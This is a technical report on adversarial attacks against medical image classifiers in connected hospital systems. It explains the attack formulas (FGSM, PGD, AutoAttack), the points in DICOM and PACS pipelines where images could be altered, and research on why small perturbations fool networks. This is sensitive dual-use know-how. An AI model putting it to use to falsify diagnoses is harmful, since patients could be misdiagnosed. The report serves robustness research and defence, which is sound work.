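# Adversarial Robustness of Medical Image Classifiers in the Internet of Medical Things

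## Connected medical imaging and adversarial perturbations

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of part of a patient's body and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", usually with a score between 0 and 1. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters until the outputs match the labels that doctors gave to a large set of example images. Developers have built classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs, pictures of skin lesions and microscope slides. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to such an image, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. The change can be too faint for a person to notice.

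Many medical images now travel over the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT), which comprises networked medical devices and the software, gateways and servers that carry and process their data. This report concerns attacks that make image classifiers give a wrong diagnosis, but the literature on AI and IoMT security often addresses other problems. *AI-driven security solutions for IoMT devices* (Hentous, Merlino and colleagues, June 2026) surveys mostly AI that protects the network by detecting intrusions, malware and odd sensor readings. Many papers on "IoMT adversarial attacks" likewise concern attacks on detectors of malicious network traffic. Those attacks must produce traffic that still functions, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that methods from continuous domains such as images tend to produce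 infeasible examples under such constraints.

### The path of an image

In a radiology department, a scanner saves its images in DICOM, the international standard for both the file format and how machines exchange the files. Nearly every X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound machine uses DICOM, and the DICOM organisation says billions of such images are in clinical use. The scanner sends the files to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them and passes them to whoever needs them. A fundus camera (which photographs the retina) or a phone clipped to a microscope may instead send its images through a gateway, an intermediate computer that collects and pre-processes data before forwarding it.

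*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes the full route a CT study takes through AI analysis at a US health system with several hospitals. When a technologist marks the study as finished, the archive checks the procedure code and filters out redundant image series, and PACS sends the rest over a private connection to a rented server in Microsoft's cloud. Software there confirms that the scan suits the task, outlines the liver and spleen, and compares their densities to look for fatty liver. The outlines return to PACS as an overlay for the radiologist to check, while the measurements go to the reporting software, where the radiologist can add them to the report with a dictation command. The round trip averaged 2.8 minutes across 991 studies over 60 days. This algorithm measures organs, but a classifier would run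 at the same point in the route.

Other hospitals run the AI on site. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a router at the University of California, San Francisco, that sends each scan to both PACS and a local AI server. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic runs 17 of its own algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. Its software chooses the algorithm by reading the DICOM tags, the text labels in each file's header, so correct analysis depends on the header as well as the pixels. After the description of one MRI series changed, an algorithm's weekly runs dropped to zero until the monitoring team traced the fault. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that such metadata is often insufficient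 for routing and recommends AI that recognises the image's contents, which would add a second image classifier to the pipeline.

The classifier can also run on or next to the device that captures the image. *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (Xu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons: faster results, less data to transmit, patient records that stay on site, and service that continues when the internet connection is poor. Developers have to shrink the model to fit small processors, for instance by quantisation, which stores its numbers at lower precision. Images travel over fewer links where they could be intercepted, but someone who gets hold of the device may be able to copy the model.

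Systems also differ in whether a person reviews the output. A person does so for all the Mayo algorithms. A radiologist who looks at a perturbed X-ray sees an ordinary X-ray and can disagree with the algorithm. Some screening programmes instead act on the output automatically, with no built-in second opinion. Patients whose retinal photographs are classified as "refer" go to a specialist, and the others go home.

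An attacker could try to alter the image at almost any point on this route, starting with the camera or the app that controls it. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, point out that AI medical devices take inputs from other manufacturers' equipment, which patients or clinics often connect after the sale, so the developer cannot foresee every weakness. For the rest of the route, Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, use a standard distinction between data in transit, at rest and in use. Encryption can protect an image in transit or at rest, but it cannot fully protect one in use, because the program processing it needs the unencrypted pixel values in memory. The current DICOM standard (2026) sets out security profiles that products may adopt and leaves security policy to the local administrator. Some DICOM servers can be reached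 from the open internet, and *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) lists the replacement of stored records among the risks.

The difficulty of an attack depends partly on where the attacker alters the image. A change made at the camera has to survive any later resizing, compression and contrast adjustment, whereas a change made on the AI server after those steps reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker computed it. In laboratory experiments, researchers mostly test the second situation by adding the perturbation directly to the array of numbers that enters the network.

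### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Adversarial attacks predate their use on medical images, and researchers had fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters by 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that barely perceptible changes could make image-recognition networks mislabel pictures they had previously classified correctly, and coined the term "adversarial examples". NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow search for these changes with a single-step formula. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) then treated attack and defence as a single optimisation problem, in which the attacker picks the change that maximises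 the classifier's error and the developer picks the parameters that minimise this maximum.

The attacker's half is the formal definition that most later experiments use:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, and f is the classifier. The perturbation δ has one number for each pixel. L is the loss, a measure of error that grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ means the largest absolute value in δ, so the constraint limits the change in each pixel to at most ε, the perturbation budget. The altered pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker raises the loss to make the classifier mislabel the image, and the attack succeeds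 when a label other than y gets the top score.

A perturbation budget of ε = 4/255 is common. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white, so this budget allows a pixel at level 100 to end up anywhere from 96 to 104, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. An attack can shift every pixel by the full amount at once, and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Radiology scanners often record 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels, and the same fraction of that range is about 64 levels.

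The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the altered image x′ in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Attackers compute it with backpropagation, as developers do in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the model's parameters. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction at each pixel, +1 or −1. If the gradient at three pixels is 3, −0.01 and 0.2, FGSM with ε = 4/255 brightens the first and third by four grey levels and darkens the second by four, even though the loss is much more sensitive to the first pixel than to the others.

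One step assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line, which in a deep network it may not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The image after t steps is xₜ, and the starting point x₀ is the original image or a random point within the budget. The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

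PGD, as people were running it, could overestimate a classifier's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to two faults. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre result. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy can also shrink until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. The classifier then looks robust only because the attack has stalled, which is a form of gradient masking. Dividing one such model's raw output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to make PGD work again.

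AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that the user does not tune. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress slows, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the classifier up to 5,000 times. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 of them. The targeted form of the scale-free loss that AutoAttack uses divides by an expression containing the third- and fourth-highest scores, so it cannot be computed for a classifier that chooses between "disease" and "no disease" and has only two scores. Anyone who reports AutoAttack results on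 a two-class task must therefore have modified the method, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing how.

### Noise and forgery

Ordinary noise, such as the grain in a low-dose X-ray, is far less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues measured the difference on handwritten digits. For one small network, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 caused an error on every image. Even when noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, 51% were still classified correctly. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, random changes raise the classifier's internal sums at some pixels and lower them at others, so the effects cancel on average, whereas adversarial changes push the sums in the same direction at every pixel. Testing a classifier on noisy images therefore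 gives little idea of how it would perform against an attacker.

Forgery changes what a person sees. *Information Hiding in the DICOM Message Service and Upper Layer Service* reports that Mirsky and colleagues used a generative network to remove signs of disease from three-dimensional scans, and that the results deceived both radiologists and screening software. An attacker who can write to the archive could also swap one patient's X-ray for another's. Such attacks require no knowledge of the classifier. The advantage of a small perturbation is that the image still looks right to anyone who checks it.

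It is not always clear whether an attack has only fooled the classifier or has also changed the disease the image appears to show. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) regenerate the whole X-ray with an image generator and set no limit on how much each pixel can change. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a single-disease task, but for only 73.8% in a multi-disease task. In the remaining cases, the attack may have changed the apparent disease, so a different answer from the classifier is not clearly an error.

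### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, what the attacker can change and by how much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's structure and parameters and can compute the gradients above directly. Few real intruders would know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

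A black-box attacker does not know the classifier's architecture or parameters. One method is to query the classifier repeatedly and observe how its output changes. Some of these attacks need the scores and others only the final label, and recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An outsider can query a phone app or cloud service that accepts uploads more easily than a server deep inside a hospital network. The other method, a transfer attack, needs no queries. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes perturbations on it with full access, and uses them against the target. This works because different networks tend to misclassify the same altered images. Szegedy and colleagues found that this happens even when the networks are trained on separate sets of examples. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, and in them the attacker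 might know the architecture but not the parameters.

How much an attacker knows about a network measurably affects the network's accuracy under attack. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against transfer attacks. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker it was measured against.

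All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an image at the time of diagnosis, after the classifier has been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by adding altered images or false labels or by tampering with the model's parameters, and the resulting fault is present in the classifier used for every patient. In federated learning, several hospitals train one model by sharing updates to it, so any participant could poison the model. A backdoor attack combines evasion and poisoning. The attacker trains the classifier to respond to a hidden pattern, then adds that pattern to an image to change its diagnosis.

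### Measures of accuracy and error

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack within a stated perturbation budget. Researchers can only measure robust accuracy with the attacks they have, so the published number is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its aim, but researchers define success differently. Many count only images that the classifier got right before the attack. If clean accuracy is 90% and the attack succeeds on 80% of the correctly classified images, robust accuracy is 18%. Pal and colleagues instead compare the classifier's answer after the attack with the true label. Read literally, that criterion would also count mistakes the classifier was already making as successes.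 For X-rays with several diseases, they count a success only when the classifier misses every disease present.

The direction of a classifier's errors matters for patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the classifier clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gets 900 patients right. If an attacker then perturbs only the ill patients' images, so that all 100 are classified as healthy, accuracy falls only from 90% to 81%, even though sensitivity falls from 90% to zero.

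Papers on two-class tasks often report a robust accuracy of 0%, which is much worse than guessing, since a coin toss is right about half the time whatever the mix of patients. At 0%, the classifier labels every ill patient healthy and every healthy patient ill, so anyone who knew of the attack could recover the correct diagnoses by reversing the answers. This happens because the attacker starts from the correct label, or from the classifier's original answer as a stand-in, and pushes each image across the boundary to the only other label. Using FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues came close to a full reversal of a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used ε = 0.25, a shift of about 64 grey levels, which people can see but which leaves the digits legible. With nine labels, random guessing would be right about 11% of the time, and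 a robust accuracy of 0% would show only that every answer was wrong, without revealing which wrong answer each patient received.

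## Theories of why small changes fool medical image classifiers

A classifier can classify thousands of X-rays correctly and still fail when every pixel in an X-ray changes by one grey level. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) lists three of the explanations researchers have proposed: images have a very large number of pixels, networks overfit (they memorise details of their training images), and networks respond almost linearly to small changes. A rival theory is that classifiers rely on real patterns that people cannot see. For medical images, researchers have also blamed textured tissue, oversized networks and the way hospitals collect and label data.

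### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel's value by that pixel's weight and adds up the results to get a score, s = w·x. Suppose that a positive score means "malignant" and that the classifier converts the score into a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and the total shift is

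ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

A linear classifier for grey images of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 weights, one per pixel. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, and an attacker changes every pixel by ε = 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score. Each pixel then lowers the score by about 0.00004 on average, and the total shift is 50,176 × 0.01 / 255, or about 1.97. A lesion that scored 1.5, a probability of 0.82 for "malignant", now scores −0.47, a probability of about 0.385, and the label changes to "benign".

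Random noise is much weaker in the same example. If each pixel independently goes up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When every weight has a size of 0.01, ‖w‖₂ is 2.24 and the shift is about 0.009. This is smaller than the attacker's shift by a factor of 224, the square root of the number of pixels.

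Larger images are not necessarily easier to attack. If a developer doubles the resolution, so that four pixels replace each old one and each carries a quarter of the old weight, the score and the attacker's maximum shift of 1.97 stay the same, while the effect of random noise halves. The number of pixels therefore explains why an attacker can shift the score so much more than random noise does. The size of the perturbation the classifier can withstand depends on ‖w‖₁ and the score's initial distance from zero.

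A deep network is nonlinear, but over a short distance its gradient acts like w, which is why FGSM works. This shows that a network with steep gradients is easy to fool. It does not explain why training produces steep gradients in directions that mean nothing to a radiologist, or why separately trained networks share them.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an answer to both questions. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Let the label y be +1 for "disease" and −1 for "no disease". A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

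E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over all patients. The feature is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A nonrobust feature correlates with the correct diagnosis, but an attacker can make that correlation negative, so that the feature points to the wrong diagnosis. For a linear feature with correlation ρ, the attacker can reduce the correlation by ε‖w‖₁, so the feature is nonrobust whenever ε‖w‖₁ exceeds ρ. Because no correlation can exceed 1, a feature whose correlation an attacker can reduce by 1.97 is nonrobust however well it predicts the disease.

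Ordinary training favors features only according to how well they predict the label. A faint grain across thousands of pixels is therefore as useful to the classifier as a visible mass if both predict the label equally well. On this account, the steep gradients come from the data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because two networks trained on similar images learn similar nonrobust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will often fool the other.

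Their main evidence was a relabelling experiment on photographs of everyday objects. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated it on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical image datasets. For each task, they first trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on the ordinary training set. For every training image that this network classified correctly, they picked a random label and used 100 steps of PGD with ε = 4/255 to alter the image so that the network gave it that label. They then stored the altered image under the random label in a new training set. A specialist looking through this set would see the familiar images with labels that made no sense.

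The team trained a new network of the same design on these images, without pretrained weights, and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels. The visible anatomy in the new training set had no systematic connection with the labels, so a network that learned only from visible anatomy should have done no better than guessing. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue in nine classes, the new network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24%, against about 11% for guessing. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a common class cannot dominate it.) On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays, it reached 81.62%, against 50% for guessing. It also did better than guessing on the other three tasks.

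Some of this success could come from visible features, because PGD may add a trace of one when it pushes an image towards a label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that random relabelling allows a slight correlation between such traces and the labels. They therefore ran a second version in which they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that visible features consistently indicated the wrong class. Crawford and colleagues reproduced this version and still found better-than-chance accuracy on the original test images. Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so visible features could account for a small part of their 59% accuracy, but are unlikely to account for its 48-point lead over guessing.

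### What happens when a network avoids these patterns

Mouton and colleagues also ran the opposite test, training networks on attacked images to discourage them from relying on nonrobust features, a method called adversarial training. Balanced accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. Across the five tasks, the drop ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points.

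The more robust networks did much better on images degraded by blur, noise, contrast changes or JPEG compression. On these images, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on PathMNIST and from 27.72% to 60.90% on OctMNIST, but there was no such gain on PneumoniaMNIST. An accuracy of 45.78% would still be far too low for clinical use. Connected devices routinely compress and rescale images, so reliance on nonrobust features can cause wrong diagnoses even without an attacker.

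Under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, the ordinary networks and the networks trained on relabelled images scored essentially zero. The adversarially trained networks kept most of their accuracy:

| Task | Balanced accuracy on ordinary images | Balanced accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 72.60% | 59.00% |
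| OrganSMNIST (abdominal CT) | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 74.75% | 64.79% |

PneumoniaMNIST and BreastMNIST have only two classes, so their AutoAttack figures depend on how the team adapted the method. On ordinary PneumoniaMNIST images, the network trained on nonsensical labels still scored within about two points of the robust one.

Mouton and colleagues repeated the clean-image comparisons with ε = 8/255 and found the same overall pattern. Of the limits they list, image size seems the most serious. Their 32 by 32 images had 1/49 as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image and lost most of the fine texture, where one would expect to find many nonrobust features. They expect similar results at higher resolution but did not test this. They also used only one network design and artificial corruptions such as blur and added noise. Images from another hospital's scanner might differ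 in ways that these corruptions do not imitate.

The experiment shows that medical images contain nonrobust features that networks can learn from, but not that every successful attack works by reversing such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran built without using nonrobust features.

### Faults of a single network

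Crawford and colleagues call attacks of this other kind "adversarial bugs" and measured how common they are. For each network under attack, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points, then compared the four networks' average output on each image before and after the attack. If the attack also changed the output of these networks, it had altered a pattern that they all used. If their output barely moved, the attack had found a blind spot specific to the original network.

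With small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks on ordinary networks were bugs. Above a certain budget, most successful attacks used nonrobust features. The bugs were also easier to undo. In one test, perturbations were designed not to transfer to other networks. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of these images went back to their correct labels, whereas ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time under the same treatment.

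These tests used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so they don't show which kind of attack is more common in medicine. Published attacks on medical images often succeed with budgets of 1/255 or less, the range in which bugs might be common. The answer would matter to an attacker who can alter an image only at the camera, because a bug may not survive later cropping and resizing. A bug would also be of little use to an attacker without access to the classifier, because bugs tend not to transfer to other classifiers.

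Crawford and colleagues also cast doubt on another of the 2019 experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a training set meant to contain mostly robust features. Ordinary training on that set had given some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained nonrobust features, so cleaning a dataset this way does not replace robust training.

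### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Mouton and colleagues' loss of accuracy on ordinary images fits a theoretical argument that, for some data, a classifier must trade accuracy for robustness. *Ignition Phase* (2025) credits Tsipras and colleagues with its theoretical basis.

Suppose that X-rays of a disease show a visible sign that gives the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, and that 10,000 pixels also carry a faint signal. Each of these pixels is on average 0.6 grey levels above some midpoint in ill patients and 0.6 below it in healthy ones, with independent random variation of 20 grey levels. A single pixel is almost useless for diagnosis, but the random variation in the average of all 10,000 is only 0.2 grey levels, so the average falls on the correct side of the midpoint for 99.9% of patients. An attacker can make an ill patient's pixels look like a healthy patient's by darkening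 each one by 1.2 grey levels, and can do the reverse by brightening them. A classifier that uses the average then gets 99.9% of patients wrong, while one that uses the visible sign is still right for 90%.

No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here. The visible sign contradicts the pixels in about 10% of patients, and in those cases the pixels are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong about only 1% of patients, so it can follow the visible sign in at most a tenth of the contradictory cases. The attack creates the same contradiction in the 90% of patients whose visible sign was correct. The classifier will follow the sign, and so answer correctly, for at most a tenth of them, which means its robust accuracy cannot exceed 9%.

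The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on its assumptions. If the visible sign were right for 99.9% of patients, a robust classifier would lose almost no accuracy. Neighbouring pixels in a real X-ray also vary together, which makes their average less informative than in the model. Experiments have to test whether real medical images resemble the model, and their results differ. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant difference on ordinary X-rays between standard and adversarially trained networks, given a large training set and separate internal normalisation for clean and attacked images. It also reports that its robust models performed well on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The 12-point loss on PathMNIST is therefore a result for one network design and training method, and the theory does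 not imply that other robust classifiers must lose as much.

### Are medical images easier to attack?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case that medical image classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of natural images. They took ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network already trained on everyday photographs, and retrained it for three two-class tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin images. PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range (ε = 1/255) cut accuracy from 91% to 0% on the retinal photographs, from 94% to 0% on the X-rays, and from 88% to 0.4% on the skin images. Even at ε = 0.3/255, accuracy on the X-rays fell to 0.56%. They wrote that attacks on natural images often need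 an ε above 8/255.

The gap between 1/255 and 8/255 reflects a difference in the attacker's goal as well as a difference in images, which weakens the comparison. Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, but took the figure for natural images from another team's targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. A two-class task has only one wrong label, but when a dataset has a thousand labels, as the standard ImageNet collection does, reaching a chosen label is much harder than reaching the nearest one.

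The chest X-ray classifier was also poor before the attack. Its area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a classifier ranks ill patients above healthy ones, was 61%, while random guessing would score 50%. Its 94% accuracy must have come mostly from labelling the common class correctly. It is unclear how far its collapse under attack generalizes to classifiers that a hospital would buy.

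Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, made a fairer comparison. They trained six network designs on seven radiology datasets and four natural-image datasets, using two-class tasks and the same training-set sizes, from 500 to 1,750 images. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and measured how much the loss rose. The radiology networks were typically more vulnerable, which supports the basic claim, though only for a one-step attack and fairly small training sets.

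This evidence gives less support to several common explanations, including the small number of classes in medical tasks. Konz and Mazurowski also limited the natural images to two classes, and a difference remained. When Ma and colleagues added a third and then a fourth class to the chest X-ray task, accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.3/255 fell from 16% to 10% and then to 3%, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 84%, so the extra classes made the task harder too.

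Small datasets cannot explain the difference either, at least in Konz and Mazurowski's experiment, where the datasets were the same size. Ma and colleagues trained their classifier on over 75,000 retinal photographs, and it still failed completely.

Standardised acquisition is a more plausible explanation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* cites earlier work that attributes the vulnerability to highly standardised images, overlap between foreground and background, similar backgrounds and scarce labels. If every chest X-ray shows the same anatomy in nearly the same place, a network can learn to use slight differences at particular positions, which a small perturbation can reverse. None of these studies varied the degree of standardisation while holding everything else constant. Skin images are a partial counterexample, because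 Konz and Mazurowski note that their framing is standardised, as in radiology, yet some of the networks they trained on them were about as robust as those trained on natural images. Ma and colleagues' skin classifier likewise kept 30% accuracy under FGSM at 1/255, while the retinal and X-ray classifiers kept 1% to 2%. "Medical images" may be too broad a category for a single explanation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites accuracies at ε = 0.004 of 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI.

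Konz and Mazurowski propose a different cause, which they call label sharpness. In a two-class dataset it is

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

where the maximum runs over all pairs of sampled images and the labels are 0 or 1. Pairs with the same label give zero, so K is 1 divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. It was about 2.5 times higher for radiology than for natural images, which makes sense, since a small tumour changes a scan's label and very few of its pixels. A classifier that fits such data has to change its answer over a shorter distance. The two researchers derive a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

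The derivation has a gap. It shows that a trained network becomes about as steep as the true labels between real images, but the bound holds only if the network is no steeper than that everywhere, including on adversarial images, which no scanner would produce. The data are also mixed. For ε = 2/255, label sharpness correlated with vulnerability across all eleven datasets, at 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the network. Among the radiology datasets alone, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.71, and among the natural image datasets it was negative for every network. Much of the overall correlation thus arises because radiology images as a group have both higher sharpness and higher vulnerability, and some third property could produce both. Konz and Mazurowski caution that other factors may contribute to the differences between the two groups.

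Uncertain labels could be one such factor. A network that fits every training label has to bend its decision boundary around each mislabelled image, which leaves correctly labelled images nearby close to the boundary. A wrong label can also inflate K directly, because K depends on a single pair of images. Two nearly identical scans given different labels by mistake would be enough. Testing this would require training on the same images before and after experts corrected the labels, which none of these experiments did.

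### Textured tissue and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues proposed two reasons, one of which is that medical images have complex biological textures. Their saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, showed much larger sensitive areas in some medical images than in natural images. They attributed this difference to texture, but they compared only a handful of examples and conceded that natural images can also have complex textures.

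Ma and colleagues put more weight on network size. ResNet-50 was designed for large collections of varied photographs, and they argued that it has far more capacity than most diagnostic tasks require. As evidence, they plotted how the loss changed around individual images and found that it rose very sharply for medical images and hardly at all for natural ones. But a loss that rises sharply under small perturbations is nearly the definition of vulnerability, so the plots show that the networks are vulnerable without explaining why. They did not train a smaller network for comparison. They cited Mądry and colleagues for the idea that overly complex networks produce sharp losses, while others cite the same paper for the finding that larger networks are easier to make robust.

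*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain five-layer network with four ResNets of 8 to 50 layers, all trained on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. All five networks reached about 95% to 97% accuracy on unaltered images. On the chest X-rays, under PGD at ε = 1, which appears to mean one grey level, the five-layer network kept 88% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 0.8%. The five-layer network was also much more accurate under attack on the other two tasks.

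This is strong evidence that the choice of network matters, but it is less clear that size is the reason. The five-layer network is shallow but not small, because it has wide layers with large filters, and its convolutions alone contain about 8.5 million weights. The ResNets also have shortcut connections between layers, which the plain network lacks. Among the ResNets, robustness did not change steadily with depth. On skin images, PGD left the 50-layer version with 44% and the 20-layer version with 38%. After adversarial training, the 8-layer ResNet was the most robust on chest X-rays and the 50-layer one on retinal scans. The 88% figure comes from a single version of PGD, and a stronger attack might lower it.

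Theory gives no clear support for blaming large networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. For n images with d pixels each and a network with p parameters, the steepness of any network that fits the data closely is at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

so keeping it low requires p to be roughly n times d. Ma and colleagues trained on 53,219 chest X-rays of 50,176 pixels each, which gives about 2.7 billion. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so by this measure it is far too small. Real X-rays do not vary freely in every pixel, however. Konz and Mazurowski estimated that the images in one chest X-ray collection vary in only about 16 independent ways, and with that number in place of d the requirement drops to about 850,000 parameters, which ResNet-50 easily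 exceeds.

The theorem also assumes that the images are distributed in a particular way, like points from a high-dimensional bell curve. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains a weaker bound, √(n/p), under which about as many parameters as images might be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes further extensions, including one to the losses that classifiers commonly use. All of these bounds are lower limits on steepness. They show that a network with too few parameters cannot be smooth, but not that a large network will be, because nothing in ordinary training favors a smooth solution over a steep one. *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that on handwritten digits, accuracy under attack generally rose with network size up to a plateau. Rodriguez and colleagues' results do not contradict the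 theorems, since a large network can be capable of a smooth solution and still not learn one.

### Easy to attack and easy to detect

Most surprisingly, Ma and colleagues found that their attacks left obvious traces inside the network. They trained simple detectors on the values the network computes just before its final decision. The detectors' AUC was above 98% for all four attacks on all three tasks. On natural images, similar detectors had often scored below 80% against some attacks. A detector trained on one attack also recognised the other three.

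Ma and colleagues explained this with maps of the image regions that most influenced each decision. In natural images, an attack moved the network's focus to another part of the same object, such as from a cat's ear to its face. In medical images, the focus moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the network's internal values became very unlike those produced by any real patient's image. This fits the idea that the networks respond to patterns spread across the whole image. The evidence is limited because none of the attacks tried to avoid the detectors. Ma and colleagues suggested that an attacker who concentrated on diseased regions might fool both the classifier and the detector.

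### From explanations to a device in use

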